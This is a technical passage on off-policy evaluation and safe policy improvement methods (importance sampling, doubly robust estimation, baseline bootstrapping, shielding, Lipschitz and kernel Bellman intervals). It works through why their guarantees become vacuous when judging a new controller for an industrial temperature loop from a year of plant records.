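Per-decision weights multiply each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, because later moves can't affect it. Early rewards therefore have small weights, and only the last ones carry the full product. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that the variance then grows no faster than the square of the horizon if the largest one-step ratio, multiplied by the discount factor, is at most one. With γ = 0.99, no ratio may exceed 1.01, but with normal dither the ratios are unbounded. If one allows a constant difference instead, discounting outweighs the growth in variance only when Δ/s is below 0.14, which corresponds to a change in gain of about 0.03. Per-decision weighting can also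 increase the variance on short trajectories. In one of their two-step examples, the variance rises from 0.12 to 0.245.

Weighted importance sampling, also known as self-normalised importance sampling, divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. The estimate then always lies within the range of the observed returns, so it looks plausible. However, *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that reducing its mean squared error by a constant can still take on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps.

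On the plant, self-normalising gives misleading estimates. The two controllers' moves differ least when the deviation is small, so the calmest day of the year gets by far the largest weight and the estimate is that day's average reward, about −2.3. By luck, this is close to the candidate's true performance. But a controller that left the valve alone would score about −2.5 for much the same reason, although its true average is about −10, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that switching the control off halves the variance. The engineer can detect the fault by checking the weights before normalising them, since they should average about one and here they are close to zero.

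Doubly robust estimation adds a model. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start from an estimate Q̂ of the return that follows each action, and its average V̂ over the new policy's actions. They then work backwards through the trajectory:

V_t = V̂(state) + ρ_t [ r_t + γV_(t+1) − Q̂(state, action) ].

The weight now multiplies only the model's error, which is small if the model is good. On a 100-step version of the car problem, this method was more accurate than ordinary or self-normalised weighting for all four new policies tested. The test used 5,000 trajectories and an old policy that chose among three actions at random.

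The car's motion is deterministic, however, and the plant's is not. Even a perfect Q̂ removes only the variance that comes from the old controller's random choice of actions. Jiang and Li prove that, without further knowledge of the system's structure, every unbiased estimator has a variance of at least

Σ E[ (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_(t−1))² × Var_t ],

where Var_t is the variance in future return that the process noise adds at step t. The squared weights are back, multiplied by the plant's noise. In the example, the disturbance contributes a variance of 1 to each new deviation and the dither only 0.0025, so almost all of the randomness is the kind that this method can't remove.

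With a deterministic incumbent, ρ is zero, the bracketed term disappears, and the estimate is just V̂, the model's prediction with no correction from the data. Jiang and Li also mention that strict confidence intervals around their estimator are usually too pessimistic, so in practice they use normal approximations, which don't provide the guarantee the engineer wants.

Counting fewer decisions also shortens the product. Guo and colleagues do this with options, lower-level policies that run for several steps once chosen. If both controllers choose among the same options and each option lasts at least J steps, the worst-case variance falls from order 2^H to order 2^(H/J). In their simulated taxi problem, with noisy observations of the taxi and its passenger, using options cut the error about tenfold.

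A plant supervisor might make decisions of this kind, choosing a setpoint once per eight-hour shift and leaving the loop below unchanged. That makes three decisions a day instead of 240. If supervisors had varied those choices, at random or for recorded reasons with known probabilities, the record could support a useful bound on the performance of a new rule for choosing setpoints. But the engineer's candidate changes the gain of the loop itself, so every six-minute move differs and the product has as many factors as before.

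*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) drops the ratios for states where the choice of action hardly matters. The worst-case variance then grows exponentially only with the number of visits to the remaining states. The method suits a robot crossing an empty room better than a temperature loop, where the valve affects the next deviation in every state.

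Incremental importance sampling, introduced by Guo and colleagues, keeps only the most recent ratios for each reward. This suits the plant better because, under the candidate, three quarters of a deviation remains after one step and about 6% after ten. With ten ratios instead of 240, the constant-difference formula would allow a change in gain of about 0.1. But dropping the older ratios adds some bias, so the result is no longer a strict bound. The single-step limit of 0.15 also still applies.

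The most powerful remedy for long trajectories avoids multiplying ratios across time steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) instead weights each recorded state by how often the new policy would visit it in the long run, relative to the old one. In the example, the deviations are normally distributed, with a variance of 5.28 under the dithered incumbent and 2.29 under the candidate. The ratio of the candidate's density to the incumbent's never exceeds 1.52, and its mean square is 1.21. If the engineer knew this ratio, reweighting the year's record would lose less than a fifth of its information.

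But the engineer doesn't know how often the candidate would visit each deviation, and finding out is nearly the same problem as finding out how well it performs. The ratio of the candidate's visit frequencies to the incumbent's therefore has to be estimated from the record. Liu and colleagues do this by requiring that the candidate's long-run distribution stay the same after one more step under the candidate. Since the recorded steps were taken under the incumbent, they must again be reweighted by the one-step action ratio. That ratio is zero if the incumbent is deterministic, and with dither its mean square is infinite for this candidate.

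The later analysis by Liu, Bacon and Brunskill has the same requirement. They show that the variance grows no faster than the square of the horizon if both the long-run ratio and the one-step action ratios are bounded. Their result assumes that the correct long-run ratio is known, and any error in estimating it adds to the error of the result. Methods that instead estimate a value function and build an interval around it face the same gap in the data.

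### Remedies for missing actions

A few methods can use a deterministic record by drawing on another source of randomness. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) uses the boundaries at which a deterministic policy switches from one action to another. Cases just either side of a boundary are nearly alike but received different actions, so comparing them reveals the effect of the action there. The paper applied this method to a Japanese online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers received a coupon, and predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost.

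Judging an arbitrary new policy this way requires assuming that the difference in average reward between two actions is the same everywhere. Without that assumption, the comparison holds only at the boundary and can be used to assess only a small shift of it. A heater that switches on below a fixed temperature has such a boundary, and an engineer might use its record to assess a slightly different switching point. But the method covers single decisions, and each switch of the heater affects the next. A valve that moves smoothly with the deviation has no boundary to compare across.

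Yeom and colleagues use the market as the source of randomness. In an advertising auction the winner is certain once all the scores are known, but the best competing score varies from one auction to the next. They estimate its distribution from past auctions and use it to approximate the probability that an advertisement with a given score would be shown. That probability replaces the zero in the denominator of the weight. When checked against a two-week live trial on a large commercial platform, the method predicted the direction of the change in click rate correctly 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the idea can guide decisions, but it doesn't provide a confidence bound. They also acknowledge that errors in the estimated distribution would bias the result.

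Tanaka and colleagues do something similar with ranked lists, using the randomness in what people click. Even if the old policy always shows the same list, people may click any item on it, so the ratio of click probabilities can replace the ratio of ranking probabilities. The estimate is unbiased if every item people might click under the new policy also had some chance of a click under the old one, and if what happens after a click depends only on the item and the user. In practice, one also has to estimate the click probabilities, and errors in their ratio carry over into the result.

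The plant's disturbance is a comparable source of randomness. After a deviation y, the next deviation is normally distributed around 0.90y under the incumbent and 0.75y under the candidate, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a typical deviation, the two centres are only 0.35 apart, so the incumbent regularly produces the temperatures the candidate would, even though it never makes the candidate's moves. The engineer could avoid the zeros by weighting by the probabilities of the next temperature.

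To do so, the engineer would need the figure 0.75, which comes from the valve's effect of 0.1. The record of a deterministic incumbent shows how the temperature moves from one step to the next with the valve following it, which gives the 0.90 but not the valve's separate effect. By contrast, an auction house can observe competing scores without changing its policy, and a website can fit its click model to lists it has already shown.

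## Trying count-based bounds

Count-based methods avoid long products of importance weights by modeling the plant one step at a time. The engineer uses the record to estimate which temperature follows each combination of temperature and valve position, then calculates how well any controller would perform in that model.

### Cells, visits and errors

The method needs a finite number of states and actions, so the engineer divides the ranges of deviations and valve movements into cells. In the worked example, deviations from −10 to 10 fill 20 one-unit cells, and the outermost cells also include readings beyond that range. The candidate moves the valve by two units per unit of deviation, so the valve range must run from −20 to 20, which takes 40 one-unit cells. This gives 800 state-action pairs.

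For each pair the engineer counts the visits, N(s,a), and how many of them led to each next cell, N(s,a,s′). The estimated transition probability is then

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a).

To measure how far these estimates can be from the truth, the method adds up the absolute errors over all the next cells. The sum lies between 0, for a perfect estimate, and 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair satisfies

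error(s,a) ≤ √[ (2/N(s,a)) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The product |S||A| appears because the bound has to hold for all pairs at once. The term 2^|S| is the number of different sets of next cells, any of which could have received too much or too little probability.

| Deviation | Visits in a year | Error bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
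| 0 to 1 | 14,800 | 0.06 |
| 6 to 7 | 290 | 0.41 |
| 9 to 10 | 3 | 4.0 |

The last bound exceeds 2, so it excludes nothing. These figures are for the valve cell the incumbent uses at each deviation. The other 39 valve cells in each row have no visits.

Autocorrelation cut the year's rows to a few thousand independent readings, but it doesn't reduce the counts here. Given the state and the action, the next disturbance is independent of earlier ones, so every visit to a cell counts in full. This holds only if the cell contains everything that matters about the state.

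### Baseline bootstrapping

Early guarantees of this kind required enough visits to every state-action pair. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), developed by Laroche and colleagues, requires them only where the new controller differs from the old one. The engineer sets a visit threshold N, and the algorithm works as follows.

1. For every pair with N visits or fewer, the new controller copies the incumbent's probability of taking that action.
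2. In each state, the rest of the incumbent's probability goes to whichever well-visited action has the highest estimated return.
3. The algorithm recalculates the returns in the estimated model and repeats step 2 until the controller stops changing.

With probability 1 − δ, the new controller is worse than the incumbent by at most

ζ = [4V_max/(1−γ)] × √[ (2/N) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ] − (estimated improvement).

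The square root is the error bound for a pair with exactly N visits. V_max is the largest absolute value a return can have, and 1/(1−γ) is the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards matter. The bound multiplies by both because it allows the misplaced probability to send the plant from the best state to the worst one, and to do so at every step. The factor 4 allows for errors in the estimated returns of both controllers. The last term credits the improvement that the model predicts, which the engineer doesn't know before running the algorithm. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives the required count:

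N = [32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²)] × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ).

Halving the permitted loss or doubling the horizon therefore multiplies N by four. Raising the confidence level increases N relatively little, because δ appears only inside the logarithm.

Wienhöft and colleagues work with a hypothetical system that has 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns no larger than 1. They allow a loss of 0.1 and require 90% confidence. The factor in front of the logarithm is 32/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 1.28 million. The logarithm is 78.3, of which 69.3 comes from 2^100. The product, about 1.0 × 10⁸, is the number of visits the original formula requires for each state-action pair.

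Their own bound removes most of the logarithm. The proof rewrites a step with many possible next states as a series of yes-or-no draws. The first draw determines whether the system moves to the first state, the next determines whether it moves to the second if it did not move to the first, and so on. Each draw has two outcomes, so 2^|S| shrinks to 2², though the intermediate draws add to the number of states. The logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which is 16.4, and the requirement falls to about 2.1 × 10⁷ visits. Only the proof uses this rewriting, so the data and the algorithm stay the same.

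At 87,600 steps a year, 2.1 × 10⁷ visits would take about 239 years, even if the plant never left that one pair. A further refinement by Wienhöft and colleagues lowers the count again but still requires more than ten million visits, which they call "infeasible in practice".

The numbers are worse for the worked example. Shifting the rewards to lie between −50 and 50 makes V_max as small as possible, 5,000 at γ = 0.99. Suppose the engineer accepts a permitted loss of 291, the candidate's whole advantage. With 800 pairs and 95% confidence, the two-successor formula requires 1.7 billion visits, or about 20,000 years of records, for each pair. Even if all of one year's rows fell into a single pair, the permitted loss would be about 41,000. Returns span only 10,000, so that bound would guarantee nothing.

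The bound is this loose mainly because it treats cells as unrelated labels. In the busiest cell, the record determines the transition probabilities to within 0.06. On a real plant, an error of that size would usually mean that the temperature sometimes lands one cell away from the prediction, which does little harm. The formula doesn't account for which cells are neighbours, so it assumes that the misplaced probability goes to the worst cell.

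### Slow plants

A discount factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps. In the example that is two hours, about one time constant, but many plant effects take longer to appear. Lengthening the horizon to a day of 240 steps multiplies N by (240/20)² = 144 if returns keep the same scale. The two-successor requirement in the published setting then rises from 2.1 × 10⁷ to 3.0 × 10⁹ visits, or about 34,000 years for one pair. If the rewards per step keep their scale instead, V_max also grows by a factor of 12, and bounding the same absolute loss takes 144² times as many visits.

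Longer steps would help, but not enough. If the controller acted once every two hours, a day would have only 12 steps, and N would fall by a factor of 400 while the number of rows fell by a factor of 20. One pair would still take about 1,700 years. The engineer also doesn't want to judge a controller that moves the valve only every two hours.

### How the number of cells grows

A hundred states are few for a plant. They correspond to two measured variables divided into ten levels each.

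| Variables, ten levels each | States | Visits per pair, original | Visits per pair, two-successor | Average visits per pair in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 219 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9.0 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁷ | 22 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 8.9 × 10¹¹ | 4.5 × 10⁷ | 0.02 |

The table keeps the other published values, including only four actions. The two-successor bound's requirement barely doubles while the number of states grows by a factor of 10,000. But the number of visits available per state-action pair is inversely proportional to the number of states, and no error bound can make up for pairs with no visits.

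Tracking past values also adds cells. A PID controller's accumulated deviation needs its own levels. If the valve takes three steps to affect the temperature, the last three valve positions need levels too. With ten levels each, those positions multiply the number of states by 1,000.

*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends baseline bootstrapping to systems whose instruments show only part of the state. It replaces the hidden state with the latest observation and the contents of the controller's memory, and assumes that a limited history is enough to predict what follows. A memory of the last k observations needs (|Z| + 1)^k settings, where |Z| is the number of different observations. For one thermometer with ten temperature levels and three remembered readings, that makes 1,331 settings and 13,310 states. The new controller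 also has to keep the incumbent's memory structure, so the method could retune a PID controller but couldn't add a new kind of memory to it.

### What coarse cells do to the Markov assumption

The formulas assume that the system is Markov, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. In the worked example, the exact deviation y has this property but a range of deviations doesn't, so using fewer, wider cells to reduce the data needed would break the assumption.

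Suppose the engineer groups temperatures into cells five units wide. Under the incumbent, the chance that the next reading will be above 5 is 17% from a deviation of 4.5, but about three in a million from 0.5. Both deviations are in the cell from 0 to 5, and which is more likely depends on the preceding readings.

Wide cells can also reverse the apparent effect of the valve. If the valve cells are half a unit wide, the record shows five different actions in that one temperature cell. The incumbent made larger corrections at larger deviations, but the counts make it look as though it had experimented with different corrections at the same temperature. They therefore suggest that small corrections keep the temperature near its setpoint.

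With a low threshold N, the algorithm would choose the smallest recorded correction in each cell, and the model would predict an average reward of about −0.3. No controller can do that well, because the disturbance alone contributes a variance of 1. The true average would be roughly −7, compared with −5.26 for the incumbent. The position within the cell acts like the unrecorded causes that mislead other methods, except that here the engineer measured it and then discarded the measurement.

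An analyst who estimates the incumbent from the record can easily make this mistake. *Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* takes the incumbent's action probabilities as an input, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for when they have to be estimated. Galesloot and colleagues use the usual estimate, the share of visits to a state in which each action occurred. In a wide cell, this makes a controller that follows a fixed formula look random. For states with no visits, their estimate gives every action the same probability. On a plant, that would mean random valve moves in conditions where the incumbent never operated, so the engineer should supply the controller's actual formula wherever possible.

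Dither alone doesn't remove the problem. With one-unit temperature cells and the example's dither, the recorded valve position still depends partly on where in the cell the temperature was. Comparing rows within one cell would give an estimate that opening the valve by one unit changes the next deviation by about −0.05, when the true effect is +0.1. To bring this bias below a tenth of the true effect, the cells would have to be about a quarter of a unit wide, so temperature alone would need 80 cells instead of 20.

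### A deterministic incumbent

When cells are narrow enough to avoid this illusion, the records of a deterministic incumbent contain only one action per state. At a deviation of 2.5 in the one-unit grid, the incumbent always uses the valve cell from −2 to −1. The other 39 valve cells have no visits, so in step 1 the algorithm copies the incumbent's probability of zero for each of them. In step 2 it gives the remaining probability of one to the best well-visited action, which can only be the incumbent's. If that action also has too few visits, the algorithm copies the incumbent's probability for it, which is one.

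The output is therefore always the old controller, regardless of the threshold or the length of the record, although the formula may still give a permitted loss in the thousands.

Variants of the algorithm have the same problem. Laroche and colleagues also test a looser version that may reduce the probability of a rarely visited action but not raise it, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. Other count-based methods lower the estimated value of uncertain actions instead of restricting the controller. One subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to 1/√N(s,a), which is infinite for an unvisited pair. Another, which Scholl and colleagues call R-MIN, gives rarely visited pairs the lowest possible return.

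A third, called DUIPI, subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error. It sometimes chose actions that were absent from the data, which Scholl and colleagues consider highly dangerous. They added a check that forbids such actions wherever possible, and performance improved strongly.

With dither, the incumbent's moves at a deviation of 2.5 scatter around −1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the algorithm could favour the stronger moves and return a somewhat stronger version of the incumbent. But the engineer's candidate would make a move of −5 there, which is 7.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the record would still contain no visits to the pairs that the candidate would use.

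### Results with a hand-tuned threshold

Researchers almost always choose N by hand in experiments, and the method then works well. Laroche and colleagues call N a hyper-parameter, a setting that the user tunes. Their first test is a five-by-five grid in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite corner. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%, and earns a reward of 1 on arrival. The incumbent controller scores 0.4 and the best possible controller 0.6. They generated 100,000 data sets, trained a controller on each, and measured the average score over all runs and over the worst 1%.

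Baseline bootstrapping did at least as well as the incumbent even in the worst 1% of cases, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded walks. Optimising the estimated model without any safeguard improved the average but fairly often produced disastrous controllers, sometimes even from large data sets. The incumbent took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of each, and a lucky example made a bad action look good. A more pessimistic method, which optimises for the worst plausible model, produced controllers that stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data, and never went to the goal.

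Wienhöft and colleagues repeated the grid test and added the boat-and-waterfall benchmark, known as Wet Chicken, and a resource-gathering task with 376 states. They did 1,000 runs for each size of data set. They set N by hand, computed the permitted loss ζ it implied, and then used their tighter bounds to find a smaller N with the same ζ. All versions improved on the incumbent in all three tests. On the grid, the improvement began with about half as much data when they used the tightest bound.

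These results are good evidence that falling back on the incumbent is a sensible precaution, but they don't support the written guarantee. Returns on the grid lie between 0 and 1, yet with N = 20, one of the thresholds used there, the original formula permits a loss of about 126 at 90% confidence. Treating N as a tuning parameter therefore gives up any guarantee of a small loss, and the safety seen in the tests is an empirical finding about those tests.

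An engineer would also have trouble repeating the tuning. The researchers found which thresholds were safe by running every resulting controller in the true simulated system. The engineer has one record and can't run the controller before certifying it.

The incumbents in these tests also chose actions more randomly than a plant controller such as a PID loop in automatic does. Laroche and colleagues state that theirs gave every action some probability in every state. On the resource-gathering task, Wienhöft and colleagues started from the best possible controller and gave each of the other actions a probability of only one in 100,000.

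Laroche and colleagues also ran a test closer to a plant's continuous measurements, using a simulated helicopter with nine possible combinations of thrust and a neural network in place of the cells. They gave each recorded state a weight that fell with its distance from the state in question, and used the sum of the weights for the same action in place of a visit count. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, the new controllers beat the incumbent on average from N = 1 upwards, and in the worst 10% of 300 runs from N = 8. A standard network without the fallback did worse than the incumbent. The theorem covers only exact counts in a finite system, so it gives no guarantee here.

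### Soft bootstrapping

A fixed threshold treats a pair with N + 1 visits as fully known and one with N visits as unknown. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget. In each state, the new controller π may depart from the incumbent π_b as long as

Σ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions and e(s,a) is the error bound for the pair. The controller can thus make a large change where the data are plentiful, or a small one where they are thin. On randomly generated systems with 50 states, the soft version beat the original both on average and in the worst runs. A deterministic incumbent still blocks it, because the error bound for an unvisited action is infinite and any change would exceed the budget.

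The guarantee for the soft version was faulty. Nadjahi and colleagues prove one theorem that limits the loss to εV_max/(1−γ), but it requires the new controller to choose actions that the model rates at least as highly, on average, as the old controller's. Their algorithms ensure this only if they stop after one round of improvement. For the full algorithms, they prove a weaker theorem, whose bound on the loss grows with the cube of the horizon. That theorem assumes that the error bound at the next state-action pair is, on average, less than 1/γ times the bound at the current pair.

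Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption can fail for any discount factor. In their counterexample, a state has one action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Each end state gets about 1/n of the first state's visits, so its error bound is about √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows the bound to be at most about 1.05 times as large, but with only two end states it is already about 1.41 times as large.

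The same thing happens in the worked example, without any special construction. From the most visited cell, the plant can only stay or move to cells with fewer visits. With one-unit cells, the error bound rises by about 6% on average from there, but the assumption allows only 1% when γ = 0.99.

Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by making every round of improvement satisfy the stronger theorem's condition, which makes it provably safe. On their two benchmarks, however, a heuristic version without a proof performed best, and the provable guarantees needed "huge amounts of data" to become useful.

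### Pooling visits across cells

An engineer who knows that several pairs behave alike can pool the visits to them. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) assumes that the user knows which pairs share the same transition probabilities, though not what those probabilities are. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. The algorithm adds up the visits to all matching pairs and compares the total with N. The original proof still applies because the pooled visits are repetitions of the same experiment.

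Engelen and colleagues also remove actions before looking at any data. They calculate the best and worst return that could follow each action, knowing only which transitions are possible. An action whose best return is below another's worst can never be the right choice, so the method doesn't need data about it. They report that these techniques together reduced the data required by several orders of magnitude across five benchmarks.

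More importantly for the plant, pooling can help even when the incumbent is deterministic. If an unvisited pair matches a visited one, the visits count for both, and the algorithm may then choose the unvisited pair. In the worked example, two pairs lead to the same next temperatures when 0.95y + 0.1u is the same for both. To match them, the engineer has to know the relative effects of the valve and the current temperature on the next temperature. That knowledge would have to come from outside the record, for instance from the physics of the heater.

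Pooling can't give the formula enough rows, because even one group containing all the data would have only 87,600, and the example needs 1.7 billion.

Factored models instead use knowledge of which variables affect which. Suppose a plant has six variables at ten levels each, and each variable's next value depends on the valve and on only three of the six. The engineer can then estimate six tables with 1,000 states each instead of one with a million. Wienhöft and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such structure reduces the data required. Process units often have this structure, since a tank's level depends on its own flows and not on a temperature three vessels away. Recycle streams and heat integration weaken it because they connect distant parts of the plant.

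### Shielding

These guarantees cover only the return, so Galesloot and colleagues combine baseline bootstrapping with a shield, which filters out risky actions. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The method uses the counts to build an interval for each transition probability, with a half-width of √[ln(2/δ_T)/(2N(s,a))], where δ_T is the share of the error rate allotted to that transition. It then calculates the highest probability, within those intervals, that each action leads to an unsafe state before a target, assuming the safest available choices afterwards.

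The shield forbids any action for which this probability exceeds a chosen limit. It also applies to the incumbent, and splits the probability the incumbent assigned to forbidden actions equally among the permitted ones.

Tests of the combination covered four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs for each and thresholds of only 3 or 7 visits. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with a shield scored better than the average run without one. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well. The shielded incumbent sometimes got worse as the data grew, because narrower intervals allowed risky actions again.

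On a plant, the intervals would be widest where the shield is needed most. Suppose a deviation of 10 trips the unit. In the one-unit grid at 90% confidence, the half-width is 0.02 for the busiest cell, 0.15 for deviations from 6 to 7, and more than 1 for deviations from 9 to 10, a cell with three visits. The method must then treat even the incumbent's move in that cell as likely to trip the unit.

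Galesloot and colleagues assume that every state has at least one action within the risk limit. If a state has no such action, their implementation permits the one closest to the limit and any others nearly as close. An unvisited valve position and the incumbent's well-proven one could then have almost the same estimated risk, and the shield would have little basis for allowing one and blocking the other.

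## Trying bounds built for continuous states

Count-based bounds are loose mainly because they treat neighbouring temperatures as unrelated. The plant behaves almost the same at a deviation of 2.4 as at 2.5, and three families of methods use this kind of knowledge in place of repeated visits. Lipschitz intervals limit how quickly returns can change between nearby states and actions. Kernel Bellman intervals assume that returns follow a smooth function of a chosen type. Bootstrapped dynamics models fit equations to the plant and use them to simulate the candidate controller.

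The Lipschitz and kernel methods both work with the Q-function. Q(y,u) is the expected return after making move u at deviation y and following the candidate from then on. For a recorded step with reward r that ends at deviation y′, the Bellman equation requires

Q(y,u) = r + γ × expected value of Q(y′, candidate's move at y′).

The engineer can calculate the candidate's move at y′, so it doesn't matter how likely the incumbent was to make it. The bound therefore needs no importance weights and no product over hundreds of steps.

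### Lipschitz intervals

A function is Lipschitz with constant η if its values at any two points differ by at most η times the distance between them. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) looks for the highest and lowest performance among all Q-functions that have this property and satisfy the Bellman equation at every recorded step. Computing the lower bound takes four steps.

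1. The engineer gives each recorded pair x_i of deviation and move a deliberately low starting value, q_i = (r_i − γηD_i)/(1−γ). D_i is the average distance from x_i to the pair that would follow it under the candidate.
2. Every other pair gets the best value that the recorded ones can support: Q_low(x) = max over j of [ q_j − η × distance(x, x_j) ].
3. The engineer recalculates each recorded pair as q_i = r_i + γQ_low(next deviation, candidate's move there).
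4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. The bound never falls, so the engineer can stop at any round and still have a valid one.

The upper bound works the same way in reverse. The gap between the two bounds is at most 2ηε/(1−γ), where ε, the covering distance, is the greatest distance from any possible pair to the nearest recorded one. If η is large enough and the plant is deterministic, the true performance is certain to lie between the bounds, so the interval has no confidence level.

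Tang and colleagues compared their lower bound with the importance-sampling bound of Thomas and colleagues on a simulated pendulum, with runs of 100 steps. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the true return, so 1 would be perfect.

| Recorded runs | 2 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz lower bound | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Thomas and colleagues, 95% | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.001 | −0.0003 |

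Over 100 steps, the importance weights shrink to almost nothing, which leaves the second bound near zero. The Lipschitz bound is already useful with ten runs, but it needs an extra assumption, and the test conditions favored it. The pendulum experiment measured distance in the features of a neural network that the researchers had already fitted to the data, and set η at about twice the norm of the network's last layer. The policies that collected the data also varied their actions. In another test, on a simulator of HIV treatment, Tang and colleagues lowered γ to 0.75 to keep the Lipschitz constant reasonable. That gives a horizon of four steps, which would be 24 minutes in the worked example.

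The constant η is the weak point because the record can't supply an upper limit for it. Tang and colleagues prove this by showing that if two different Q-functions satisfy all the recorded equations, adding any multiple of their difference to either one gives another function that satisfies them, and a large enough multiple makes that function as steep as one likes. The data can show that a chosen η is too small if the lower bound rises above the upper bound somewhere, but passing that check doesn't show that η is large enough. A formula gives a safe η from the steepness of the reward and of the plant's response, but it covers only the optimal policy and policies that ignore the state, so it doesn't cover the candidate. It also requires the plant's response, which the engineer is trying to find out.

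### The Lipschitz bound on the example

The incumbent's records all lie on the line u = −0.5y. At any deviation y, the candidate's move is 1.5|y| away from the recorded one. Measuring instead to the nearest record at any deviation reduces the distance only to 1.34|y|. A second year of data adds more points on the same line, so the candidate's moves stay as far from the records as before.

Tang and colleagues also assume that the same move in the same state always has the same result, but the disturbance makes the result vary. The maximum in step 2 therefore favours recorded pairs that were followed by a lucky disturbance, so the "lower bound" may be above the true value.

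Even if the engineer could average the noise away and knew the true Lipschitz constant, which is about 55, the lower bound on the candidate's return would be roughly −9,000. The constant is that large because near a deviation of 10, one more degree lowers the return by about 55. The bound is far below the incumbent's return of −526 and close to the lowest possible return of −10,000, although the candidate's true return is −235. The general formula for the gap is looser still. If the valve can move 20 units either way, the covering distance is 22 and the formula allows a gap as large as 250,000.

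The bound is loose partly because ordinary distance counts one unit of valve movement as much as one degree, although the valve matters far less. With separate constants, 55 per degree and 3.7 per unit of valve movement, the bound improves to roughly −1,500, which is still nearly three times as bad as the incumbent's return. The 3.7 also depends on the valve's effect of 0.1, which the engineer doesn't know.

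Dither widens the line into a band, so the candidate's moves have close neighbours when deviations are small. At typical deviations, the candidate's moves still lie far outside the band, as they did when the engineer counted visits.

### Covering distance in more dimensions

A second difficulty is that, even if the record varies every input, the covering distance shrinks slowly as data accumulate on a real unit with many variables. Tang and colleagues note that this distance typically shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of points and d the number of dimensions, provided that the data cover the region the new policy visits. The table applies this rate to the example's 87,600 rows a year, with each variable scaled from 0 to 1 and constant factors left out.

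| Dimensions, states and actions together | Gap after one year | Record needed for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 40 hours |
| 3 | 0.02 | 33 days |
| 6 | 0.15 | 730 years |
| 10 | 0.32 | 117 million years |

In ten dimensions, a year of data leaves gaps of about a third of each variable's range. Halving those gaps would take 1,024 times as much data.

Plant variables tend to move together, so the effective dimension is smaller than the number of instruments. But they move together partly because of feedback. If the old controller follows u = −0.5y, the records cover that one-dimensional line very densely, but they don't help evaluate a candidate controller that leaves it.

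### Kernel Bellman intervals

Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, allow for random disturbances. For any proposed Q-function, each recorded step has a residual, the amount by which the function misses the Bellman equation:

R_i = r_i + γQ(next deviation, candidate's move there) − Q(x_i).

Averaging the squares of these residuals would be misleading. A disturbance makes the residual of even the correct Q-function non-zero, and squaring stops positive and negative disturbances from cancelling. Feng and colleagues therefore multiply the residuals of different steps together and give more weight to steps that lie close to each other:

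L(Q) = (1/n²) Σ R_i R_j K(x_i, x_j), K(x_i, x_j) = exp(−|x_i − x_j|²/h²).

K is the kernel, and h sets how close two steps must be to count as neighbours. Disturbances at different steps are independent, so their products average out, while a systematic error in Q doesn't. Terms that pair a step with itself remain, but their share of the total shrinks as the record grows.

With probability 1 − δ, the correct Q-function has a loss L of no more than about

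λ = 2ℓ √[ ln(2/δ)/n ], ℓ = 4r_max²/(1−γ)²,

where r_max is the largest absolute reward. The lower bound is the worst performance among all functions whose loss is at most λ and whose norm, a measure of size and roughness combined, is below a limit that the user sets. The threshold has to hold only for the correct Q-function, and for that function the proof doesn't need independent rows. One long plant record would therefore qualify.

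The experiments used a simulated pendulum and a puck on a hill, with 20 runs of 50 or 100 steps by default, γ = 0.95 and 50 repetitions. The intervals contained the true value and narrowed as the number of steps grew. The researchers made the data-collecting policies more random than the policies under test to encourage exploration. Describing the Q-function with fewer features also tightened the intervals, but the researchers note that this raises the risk of leaving out the true function. A narrow interval may therefore result from a restrictive assumption as much as from informative data.

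In the worked example, with rewards shifted to lie between −50 and 50, γ = 0.99 and a year of rows, the threshold λ is about 1.3 million. A function that assigns every pair the lowest possible return, −5,000 on the shifted scale, has residuals of at most 100. Its loss is therefore at most 10,000, well below the threshold. The norm limit would be unlikely to exclude it either, because the function is flat and the correct function has values of similar size, near +4,800. The bound is therefore vacuous, and the engineer would need at least 1.8 billion rows, or about 21,000 years of records, to rule out this one function.

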